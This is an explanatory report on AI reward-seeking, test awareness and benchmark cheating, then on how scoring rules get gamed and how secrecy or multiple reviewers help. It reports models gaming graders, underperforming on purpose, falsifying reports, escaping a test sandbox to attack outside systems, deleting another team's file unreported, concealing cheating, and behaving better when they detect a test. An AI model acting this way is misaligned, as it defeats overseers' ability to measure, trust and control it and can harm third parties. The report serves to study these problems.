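A model can learn to write persuasive answers without an internal representation of the reader. But many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning is about how someone will score the answer.

Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI and Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* in March 2026. It describes how such reasoning grew while OpenAI trained its o3 model, during a stage that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. In games such as Dungeons & Dragons, a player is metagaming if he uses knowledge from outside the story to choose his character's actions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in front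 of it.

On tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, the share of samples in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It never wrote this on capability tests, but its broader reasoning about scores and oversight increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. In a task that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning barely changed.

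Incentives affected how often the model reasoned about the evaluation. The instructions for one quiz said that developers would not deploy a model that scored above a certain threshold. Reasoning about the evaluation became much more common over training with these instructions, but not when the researchers changed them so that a score below the threshold would block deployment.

As the model reasoned more about graders, its rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed about as high in many of the alignment tests. In one, where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, the rate fluctuated and ended about where it started. The researchers saw very little successful reward hacking during training. They also looked for signs that the model had taken on a villainous character and found none. They regard metagaming as a useful way of thinking that is harmless by itself, but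 that a model would need in order to get around its overseers.

Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, had uneven effects. Between the end of the capabilities stage and the released model, metagaming on an impossible programming task fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. On the quiz, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance and similar misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the log task, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%, but OpenAI could not tell whether the model had come to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

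Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT.

### Measuring reward-seeking directly

Written reasoning is a poor measure of reward-seeking because the beliefs a model writes down may not be the ones it acts on. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. The study, published in July, was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research.

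A simple way to test whether a model tends to please its grader is to put information about the grader in the prompt. In one case, a user asked a version of a model from late in training for a random odd number, and a stray block of text in the prompt seemed to show that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. But models can treat what is in a prompt as suspect, so this method does not measure the tendency reliably. The researchers therefore trained the model further on invented academic papers, news articles and textbooks that all presented some claim about graders as true.

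Teaching the model a single belief about graders would still leave the result ambiguous. Python programmers can write the same operation as a one-line "list comprehension" or as a "for-loop", which takes several lines. Suppose the invented documents suggest that graders reward comprehensions, and the model starts to write more of them. It may be doing so to please the grader, because it inferred that users like comprehensions, or just because it was trained on so much text about them.

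To rule these out, the researchers made the grader disagree with somebody else. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops, and another copy on documents that say the reverse. Then they compared how often each copy wrote comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader rewards comprehensions − rate when the grader rewards for-loops

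Three imaginary models show how the measure works.

| Imaginary model | Comprehensions when the grader rewards them | Comprehensions when the grader rewards for-loops | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Follows the developer | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Likes comprehensions and ignores both | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

A model's own taste in code cancels out, and so does any effect of having read a lot about comprehensions, because both copies did.

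Højmark and colleagues applied this to several versions of o3 saved during its capabilities training. The gap in the grader's favour on three neutral features of coding style tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. They also set the other authorities, including the user, the developer and an invented EU regulation, against one another. Those gaps stayed small and changed much less, so training had made the model more responsive to graders specifically, not to authority in general.

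The researchers found the same pattern with honesty. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, and then cannot finish the task without it. In another, it faces penalties unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The early version of o3 behaved much the same whichever it was taught, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it was taught the grader rewards. A developer who tested only the copy taught that the grader rewards honesty would have overestimated the late version's honesty.

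Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Two came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had trained them to reward-hack. The one based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, had an average grader gap of 86 points on comprehensions, against 33 for the same model without that training. The gap changed far less in the other, based on Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had already judged to have absorbed reward hacking less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, one of four coding tests they tried, every copy's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to flatter.

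These checks make it likely that the gap measures what it should, but the main result concerns versions of o3 without safety training. It is good evidence about the effects of capabilities training, but weaker evidence about the models that companies release. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b also had a gap of 33 points, so a model can favour its grader without being trained to cheat. The honesty tests matter more than the coding-style tests because a model gives up nothing by switching coding styles. A large gap in coding style therefore shows that the model favours its grader, but not how much harm it would do for a better score.

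Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model that always skips difficult tests may do so out of a narrow habit, without considering a grader. A reward-seeking model whose grader is hard to fool may do honest work as long as it expects the grader to check. Højmark and colleagues worry that such a model would be hard to correct, since punishing it for bad behaviour might only change its beliefs about what graders reward.

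### Pursuit of reward or habit?

Some sceptics accept this experiment but doubt that reward-seeking explains much of what models do in ordinary use. They argue that a model pursuing approval would drop a trick once it learned that the trick no longer worked. Yet a coding assistant may keep overstating its success when the only person judging its work has said he hates this, even after the assistant has agreed that he does. The sceptics compare this to a reflex, a behaviour that was rewarded in training and persists where it no longer helps. Similarly, a consultant who pads bibliographies out of habit would do so even for a client who had asked for a short one.

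They also object to the idea of metagaming. A capable reader of any prompt will consider who wrote it and why, so noticing that a task looks like a test may be no more than good comprehension. Talk of "what the grader wants" may also be an excuse. In that case, the model would have taken the shortcut anyway, and its reasoning about graders did not cause the choice.

Researchers who take reward-seeking more seriously reply that models from several companies cheat fairly regularly in everyday programming. They add that the grader gap shows models' behaviour changing with their beliefs about the grader, which would not happen if the behaviour were a fixed reflex. Both sides may be right, since a model could pursue reward flexibly in tasks that resemble its training and have only leftover habits elsewhere.

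In experiments on groups of AI models, more of them cheated when they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks by themselves. The agents were copies of six leading models and could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% of the agents cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

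Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat, marking it as accepted or rejected. An agent that cared only about its score should avoid a rejected cheat, unless it expected better luck than its teammate, and an agent that only imitated others should ignore the label. Nearly every agent copied an accepted cheat, and most copied a rejected one. When the rejection came from an AI reviewer, 34% still cheated. So the evaluator's approval made agents more likely to cheat, but many cheated without it.

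The exposure had lasting effects. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Tests of one agent at a time may therefore underestimate how often the same model cheats in a team.

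Other evidence suggests that the kind of grader matters. In *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, researchers compared the internal activity of the model Qwen3.6-27B on pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said that a program would grade the answer, and the other said that a person would. The researchers then pushed the model's activity towards the pattern for automatic grading, which changed how often it told falsehoods, took violent actions in test scenarios and hacked its reward. They trust the result but are unsure how to interpret it. The result resembles the behaviour of the online workers who wrote differently when they expected ChatGPT to judge their captions, though the workers had an obvious reason to care more about a person's opinion.

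The difference between pursuit and habit matters greatly for predictions about more powerful models. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has warned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models that learn to game the grading could eventually take control from humans.

A set of learned reflexes would be unlikely to lead to a takeover. But a system that pursued its score flexibly and could plan far enough ahead might find that it could score higher by controlling the people and machines that grade it than by doing the work. The grader gap is evidence of this flexibility, at least in o3 before its safety training, but it does not measure how far ahead a model plans.

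*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Such sustained, coordinated work is hard to put down to reflex alone, but it was aimed at a score on one test, which is a good deal less than a plan to take power.

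### How often do current models cheat?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives them hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. The exercises have rules about what a model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking those rules or going outside the task to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the institute tested five models, and that most would not admit to cheating when asked.

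All five models sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked the computer they were running on, or probed the test software for the answer. In one exercise, which was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

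More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, so AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a lot. AISI counted cheating attempts with an AI monitor that may miss some, so its counts are minimums. Asking the models was not a reliable way to detect cheating, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time, perhaps sometimes because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

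Cheating on this scale distorts measures of ability. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and had every attempt checked for cheating. When the models were not warned against cheating, they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but more than a third of those passes involved cheating. The average was 26.1% when only honest solutions counted. Cheating inflated some models' results as much as fivefold.

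According to AISI, cheating also significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AISI adds that checking for cheating slows evaluators down, and that in the worst case cheating can make their results invalid.

By the end of 2026, some models cheated far less than others. In December, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines the tracker's results with others that Faisal reports.

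| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain because the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a possible conflict of interest, but it pays for the public tests itself.

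Rates from different tests are not comparable, because the tasks offer different opportunities to cheat. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found rates between 0% and 13.9% among 13 earlier models, on tasks with shortcuts such as skipping a check or guessing an answer from nearby files. The rates varied with how the models were trained, which is consistent with AISI's view.

### Better behaviour or better test recognition?

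A low rate may mean that a developer has trained most of the gaming out of a model, or that the model detects tests and behaves well during them, as Volkswagen's cars did. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that they stay out of training data and models can't memorise them. A model could still detect that a task looks staged.

In November 2026, a researcher using the name peralice ran a small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, that gave two Claude models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra sentence, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

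| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 seemed to be the first model whose cheating depended on whether someone told it about a test. It also cheated less often than the older model when no one mentioned a test, which could be a real improvement or a sign that it often inferred there was one.

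The four percentages in the table don't show how much of Fable 5.2's improvement came from recognising tests. Suppose it cheats 7% of the time when it believes it is in a test. If it never suspected a test in the runs without the extra sentence, it cheats 34% of the time when unsuspecting, well below the older model's 57%. But if it suspected a test in half of those runs, it must have cheated in 61% of the other half to average 34%. It would then be no more honest than the older model when it thought nobody was measuring, and the whole improvement would have come from recognising tests.

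The experiment has other weaknesses, and peralice calls the findings "very tentative". The work took a couple of days, and because such tests are expensive, it covered only one change to the prompt. The original title called the model "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice changed it after a comment by another researcher, Tim Hua, left peralice no longer sure that this was true.

The extra sentence may also have worked as a hint about what the user wanted. In Kouremetis's study, prompts that forbade cheating cut it from 33.0% to 8.5%, a fall about as large as Fable 5.2's. However, four models cheated more when warned, and some of the rest switched from searching the web to probing the test system. A model that treats "measures agent behaviour" as a request for good behaviour is following instructions, as its developers want. The older Fable barely reacted to the sentence, but it may have been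 worse at responding to hints. A better experiment would compare a sentence about testing with one that asked for honest work without mentioning a test.

Graders may also have missed some of the cheating. Fable 5.2 hardly ever seemed to cheat on most of the tasks in a benchmark that peralice's group was developing, and peralice at first assumed that the few reported cases were grader errors. A closer look showed that the model's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from its code, and that the difference mattered. The descriptions concealed the cheating, whether or not the model had anything that amounts to an intention to hide it. The average cheating rate across the whole benchmark was about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5, though the two models tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests. Fable 5.2 also exploited known flaws in the grader for another task.

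Anthropic's tests suggest that its models increasingly act on the belief that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures from the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI judge used an investigator's readings of the model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. It found such cases in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

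Anthropic was criticised for not saying how the choices changed, or by how much. o3's reasoning about graders accompanied good behaviour in some tests and bad behaviour in others, although one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what will score well, for example by concluding that it should obey a dangerous instruction when the testers hoped it would refuse. Without knowing the direction of the change, a reader cannot tell whether the audit made Mythos 5.2 look better or worse than it is.

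Test recognition probably does not fully explain the low rates. The most capable models should be best at spotting a test, so if recognition were the whole explanation, they should have cheated least in AISI's exercises. AISI found no such pattern. But it ran those exercises months before Fable 5.2 appeared, and models' ability to act on a suspicion that they are being tested may be new. The evidence is consistent with both better training and better recognition lowering the rates, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

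Models' behaviour outside the tests provides a further check. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, similar to the one AISI set by accident. Anthropic also expects reward hacking in training to become harder to reduce as models advance.

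## Can a better or secret scoring rule prevent gaming?

When producers find a gap in an evaluation, evaluators usually change the evaluation, as Anthropic did when it added tests for behaviour that its audits had missed. The tram council could also change its scoring rule, by having the reviewer measure research more accurately, letting the score count for less, no longer telling consultants how he awards points, or repeatedly changing what he looks at.

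### When a cleaner score leads to more gaming

*Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that making a score harder to game doesn't always reduce gaming. The effect depends on how a market turns scores into rewards. If scores set prices, such as wages or the terms of a loan, making a score harder, but not impossible, to game can increase gaming.

The earlier worked example can illustrate why. At its highest stakes, *k* = 10, users trusted the score so little that they inferred only 0.2 units of quality from each extra point. Suppose the reviewer now gets software that detects some irrelevant citations, so padding that used to add one point adds only *s* points. Call *s* the score's exposure to gaming. What a consultant earns from that much padding is

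reward for padding = stakes × trust × exposure = *k* × *b* × *s*

If the software halves the exposure and nothing else changes, the reward for padding also halves. But users notice that the score has become more reliable, and their trust in it, *b*, rises from 0.2 to 0.45. Because trust more than doubles while exposure only halves, the reward for padding is now higher than before, and consultants pad more.

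The table lists padding as the points it would have added before the software. Trust now satisfies *b* = 1/(1 + *s*⁴*k*²*b*²), because lower exposure affects both how much consultants pad and how much the padding changes their scores.

| Exposure (*s*) | Trust (*b*) | Reward for padding | Average padding if scores set prices | Average padding if rank decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
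| 0.5 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

In this example, improving the score increases padding only while gaming accounts for more than half of the variation in scores, which agrees with Gans and Kominers's condition. At stakes of 2 or less, any improvement reduces padding. Even when padding increases, the score becomes more accurate, so a council that only wants to choose good consultants should still buy the software. The extra padding harms the consultants, who spend more on it, and also harms the reports if it takes time away from research.

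The last column covers a council that gives a fixed number of contracts to the highest scorers. The council's trust in the scores then makes no difference, because the top scorers win contracts however reliable it thinks the scores are. A cleaner score bunches the consultants together, so each extra point overtakes more rivals, but this offsets only part of the fall in exposure. (The column assumes that the value of a point is inversely proportional to the spread of scores, and it starts from the same amount of padding.) Gans and Kominers find that improving the score never backfires when places go by rank. A university with a fixed number of places can therefore expect a cleaner exam to reduce gaming, but a lender that sets interest rates by credit score can't be sure that a cleaner score will do the same.

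### Agreement with human ratings

An evaluator also needs a way to tell whether a new measure is better. Developers of automatic measures for text usually check how closely the scores match people's ratings of ordinary work. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether measures that do well on this check also resist gaming, using reviews of papers and essays, summaries, and answers to questions. Each measure scored a text by comparing it with a reference text for the same task.

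The researchers then altered the texts without adding information, for example by appending the same empty sentences to every text, rewording the texts, or making their opinions more extreme. AI judges agreed with human raters better than any other measure did on all four sets of texts that had suitable ratings, but the alterations still significantly raised the scores they gave in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the model.

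The most reliable alternative breaks the reference into separate statements and asks a language model which of them the text supports. The score is the fraction supported minus the same fraction for a reference from an unrelated task. Suppose a review of a paper supports six of the ten statements in its own reference and one of the ten in the unrelated one, for a score of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the reviewer adds generic praise that matches one more statement in each, the score stays at 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

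The alterations did not significantly raise this measure's scores in any of the 30 tests. The measure used Claude Haiku 4.5, which the same alterations had fooled in 20 of 30 tests when it graded the texts directly. So the improvement came from asking the model a different question.

The design relies on a theorem in information theory that rewriting a text without new knowledge of the subject cannot increase the information it shares with the reference. But a language model can only estimate that information, and a producer could exploit errors in the estimate. The measure also agreed less well with human raters on one set of peer reviews, where its correlation with their ratings was 0.20, against 0.54 for the best AI judge.

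Resistance to manipulation is not worth much by itself, because a measure that gives every text the same score is also impossible to game. A related measure that compared whole texts also resisted all 30 manipulations, but its score did not fall in 15 of 37 tests where the researchers removed or corrupted information. The version using separate statements failed only three of these tests. In all three, a model had written the text from very little material, such as a headline and an opening paragraph. Two of the better AI judges did worse on such texts, often scoring them above the originals.

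Xu and colleagues used a fixed list of tricks and did not search for new ones, whereas a search program in Gozel's experiment found errors in an AI judge that nobody had thought to list. The tram council would also need a second, independent report to compare with the consultant's before it could use this measure.

### Giving the score less weight than it deserves

The council can make padding less profitable even if it cannot stop consultants from doing it. Frankel and Kartik recommend giving a score less weight than its accuracy seems to justify, and committing to that weight in advance.

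In the worked example with stakes of *k* = 1, users settle on a weight of 0.68, which predicts quality best given how much consultants game in response to it. If the council instead announces a weight of 0.59 and keeps to it, consultants game less and the scores become a better guide to quality. The council's average squared error falls from 0.32 to 0.29, and the average cost of gaming falls by a quarter.

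Lowering the weight means the council ignores some of the information in the scores. But a small cut loses very little, because a weight slightly below the best one predicts almost as well. When the weight drops from 0.68 to 0.67, the gain from more informative scores is more than ten times the loss from underusing them. As the weight falls further, the loss grows faster than the gain, and at 0.59 another cut would no longer help.

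Once the reports are in, the council will be tempted to break its promise. The consultants have gamed less than usual, so the scores are more reliable, and a weight of 0.74 would now predict best. Switching to it would improve this year's choice, but next year's consultants would expect another switch and game more, and the weight would end up back at 0.68. To avoid this, the council could publish the formula in the tender and let losing bidders challenge any departure from it.

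A commitment also does little good if the council is one of many clients. Consultants would keep padding for the others, and the council would make worse use of the same scores. Frankel and Kartik expect the same of banks that use credit scores and colleges that use admission tests. They suggest that a government could improve accuracy by intervening in such markets, since no single bank or college has a reason to rely less on the scores.

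The gains are usually modest. When quality and gaming skill are unrelated, the best cut to the weight is never more than about 21%, however high the stakes. At *k* = 10, it reduces the squared error only from 0.80 to 0.77. Committing to a lower weight can help far more when the best gamers tend to be the worst producers, as may be true of sellers who buy fake reviews. In the most extreme cases, the score is almost worthless at the usual weight but reveals quality almost perfectly at the lower one.

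An evaluator that combines several measures should reduce the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. A credit score, for example, could rely more on how long someone has been borrowing and less on how much of their credit limit they are using this month, if the second is easier to change just before being scored.

### Keeping producers guessing

In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of the syllabus their exam would cover, so they would have to learn all of it. Critics of performance targets for English hospitals made a similar argument in 2004. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this argument holds.

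Producers can game a scoring rule when it is public. For example, when *U.S. News* ranked American law schools by a published formula, some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test score, or created make-work jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

In a model by Ederer and colleagues, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks. The worker finds one of them easier, but the employer doesn't know which. To get him to do the harder task, she has to pay more for it, but a worker who finds that task easy would then do nothing else. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of simple, published pay rates will get both kinds of worker to do both tasks, even if the worker can choose between several contracts.

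A random scoring rule can prevent gaming. Suppose the tram council wants a careful traffic forecast and a careful cost estimate, and a consultant has ten days to produce both. Each day he spends on the part he finds easier earns 1.1 points, and each day on the other part earns 1. If the council pays $500 per point, he earns $5,500 by spending all ten days on the easier part and $5,250 by splitting them equally, so he neglects the harder part.

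Now suppose the council will toss a coin after he submits the report, and pay $1,000 a point for one part and nothing for the other. If he spends all ten days on the easier part, he gets either $11,000 or nothing. If he divides them equally, he gets either $5,500 or $5,000. Dividing his time costs him $250 on average, but removes the 50% chance of working for nothing. Most people would accept that trade, so the coin toss would lead most consultants to work on both parts, whichever one they find easier.

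A consultant who didn't mind risk would still spend all ten days on the easier part. A large firm with hundreds of such contracts might do this, since its wins and losses would roughly cancel out. Consultants who do mind risk may want a higher fee to accept it. Ederer and colleagues show that a published rule is better if the worker doesn't mind risk enough, if the employer cares little about balance, or if the employer already knows which task the worker finds harder and can pay more for it. The random rule is better when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task, because a small risk is then enough to make him balance them. These comparisons cover only simple pay rules. A complicated enough published contract could do at least as well, but the worker might not understand it.

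### Private tests of AI models

Public benchmarks cover only some of what people use AI models for. A developer that knows which kinds of task a benchmark contains can train for those and neglect the rest, even if it never sees the questions. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues ask whether private, random tests would make developers train more broadly.

They model evaluation as a game. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then trains a model, and the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score. The developer wants a high score. The evaluator wants the model to do well on average across every task that matters to society, with more weight on the tasks that matter more. But the evaluator doesn't know all of these tasks, and the developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't.

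Suppose people care equally about coding, translation and medical advice, but a public benchmark tests only the first two. With another month of training, a developer could improve its model's coding by 1 point or its medical advice by 20. It will choose coding, because medical advice cannot affect the score. Changing the weights on coding and translation would not help. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any fixed, published set of tasks that leaves something out, there are circumstances in which the developer's best choice is not the best one for society.

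Now suppose the evaluator will secretly draw one task from those it can test, and the developer thinks all three abilities are equally likely to come up. A month on coding raises the developer's expected score by a third of a point, and a month on medical advice raises it by almost 7 points. The developer will therefore improve the medical advice, even if the evaluator has no medical test, as long as the developer believes there might be one.

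The method depends on what the developer believes. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss is at most 4*B* times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and what society values. *B* is the largest possible loss, and the distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two match. Suppose society values coding, translation and medical advice equally, but the developer thinks the test has a 40% chance of covering coding, 40% translation and 20% medical advice. The distance is then about 0.13, and the loss is at most about 0.53*B*. A developer that is certain the test won't cover medical advice has no reason to improve its model's medical advice.

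Unlike Ederer and colleagues' scheme, this one works on developers who don't mind risk, because the evaluator here cares only about the weighted average. If society needed every ability to reach some minimum, a developer could still do well on average while neglecting the abilities hardest to improve.

### Why a secret test wears out

A score based on one task is very noisy. Suppose one model can solve 70% of tasks and another 60%, and each gets a single task at random. The better model scores higher 28% of the time, the worse one scores higher 18% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time. With 100 tasks each, the worse model scores higher about 6% of the time. But developers learn something about what the evaluator tends to test from each task they see.

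Truong and colleagues put a limit on the damage. If the evaluator reveals *k* tasks a round for *t* rounds, out of *F* tasks in all, society's loss is at most

4*B* × *kt* / (*kt* + *F*)

Here *k* is a number of tasks, not the stakes. The formula assumes that the developer knows all *F* tasks and starts with beliefs that match what society values. Those initial beliefs carry as much weight as *F* observed tasks, and each task the evaluator reveals adds the weight of one task. The fraction is therefore the share of the developer's updated beliefs that comes from watching the evaluator.

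With 10 tasks a round and 1,000 in all, the limit on the loss is 0.04*B* after one round and 0.36*B* after ten. The limit exceeds *B* once *kt* passes a third of *F*, which here happens in the 34th round. From then on it is uninformative, because the loss can never be more than *B*. If the evaluator revealed only one task a round, the limit would stay below *B* for 333 rounds, but the scores would be much noisier.

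The actual damage may be far smaller than the limit. Truong and colleagues ran a simulation using 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a standard test. The loss from leakage stayed below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks.

Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind would not solve this problem. It stops developers from training on the answers, but they still learn which kinds of question come up. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to keep adding the kinds of task it has neglected. It can find these through, for example, users' complaints or reports of failures its tests did not predict.

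In their model, the evaluator shifts a fixed share of its test towards such a gap each round, so what developers learned in earlier rounds gradually goes out of date. With these shifts, the loss in the simulation rose at first and later fell. An evaluator that updates its test faster can also reveal more of it. Truong and colleagues give a rough formula for balancing noise against leakage. With 1,000 pass-or-fail tasks, half of which the model passes, the formula gives about five tasks a round if the evaluator shifts a tenth of its test each time, and about seven if it shifts a fifth.

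Few evaluators update that quickly. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. In the simulation, results were worst when evaluators revealed many tasks and rarely updated them, as many benchmarks do.

### What secrecy costs

A secret rule is rarely equally secret from everyone. A consultant who used to work with the tram reviewer knows what he looks for, but a newcomer doesn't. A rule that only some consultants know may do more harm than a public one, because it widens the differences in gaming skill that make scores less informative. Producers can also work out a hidden rule by trial and error if the evaluator, like many AI judges, will score any number of drafts.

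Secrecy also makes it harder for honest producers to improve. A consultant who knew that the reviewer compared old forecasts with real traffic could make the same comparison before submitting a new forecast. Kleinberg and Raghavan's teacher, who got her student to study by adding two marks together, would have gained nothing by hiding that rule. Secrecy is more useful when the evaluator can't find a rule that rewards the right work.

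Random tests can also be unfair to individual producers. Two equally good consultants may get different scores because one happened to spend more time on the part that counted. Their luck should even out over many contracts, but a small firm that loses its first two may go out of business before it can bid for a third.

Evaluators may also keep a rule secret for self-interested reasons. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that secrecy can hide an evaluator's errors and biases as well as protect against gaming. They mention a program Amazon developed to screen CVs, which systematically disadvantaged women. An evaluator with a bad rule may find it easier to keep the rule secret than to fix it, and can always say that publishing it would help people cheat. Cofone and Strandburg therefore argue that regulators should not take such claims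 at face value, and that disclosure may sometimes be justified even when the danger of gaming is real.

They also argue that disclosure can be partial. An evaluator could show its full rule to an inspector but not to the people it scores. It could also publish how often it makes mistakes, and for which groups, without revealing how to earn points. Suppose the tram reviewer rejected 5% of the sound reports from large firms and 30% of those from small ones. Publishing these figures would not help a consultant pad his bibliography. But under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, such a gap would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the council would have to rebut it to keep the rule secret.

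The proposal is easiest to apply where mistakes eventually become known, as when a borrower with a good credit score fails to repay a loan. It is harder to apply to the tram reports, because nobody has checked the sources of the ones the reviewer rejected, so nobody knows how many of them were sound.

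## Does using several different evaluators help?

If a council's consultants game every scoring rule it tries, the council could send each report to several reviewers. This works well if the reviewers make different mistakes.

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of the flaws in the reports. If their misses are independent, a flaw gets past three of them only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that 10% of flaws lie in a blind spot they all share, perhaps because none of them opens the sources. Each still misses 20% of flaws in total, so he misses a ninth of the flaws outside the shared blind spot, and those misses are independent. With *n* reviewers,

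share of flaws that nobody catches = 10% + 90% × (1/9)ⁿ

| Reviewers | Missed by all, if misses are independent | Missed by all, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

When reviewers share a blind spot, adding a second reviewer almost halves the number of flaws that get through, but a third hardly helps, and at least 10% of flaws get through no matter how many reviewers there are.

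The shared blind spot matters even more when a producer searches for flaws that pass. It accounts for half of the flaws that get past one reviewer and almost 99% of those that get past three. A consultant who keeps using whatever passes will therefore end up with shortcuts that fall in the blind spot, even if he doesn't know what the reviewers overlook. If he tries twenty kinds of shortcut, his chance of finding one that gets past three reviewers is 15% if they are independent and 88% if they share the blind spot. Once he finds one, he can use it again in every later report.

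### Ensembles of reward models

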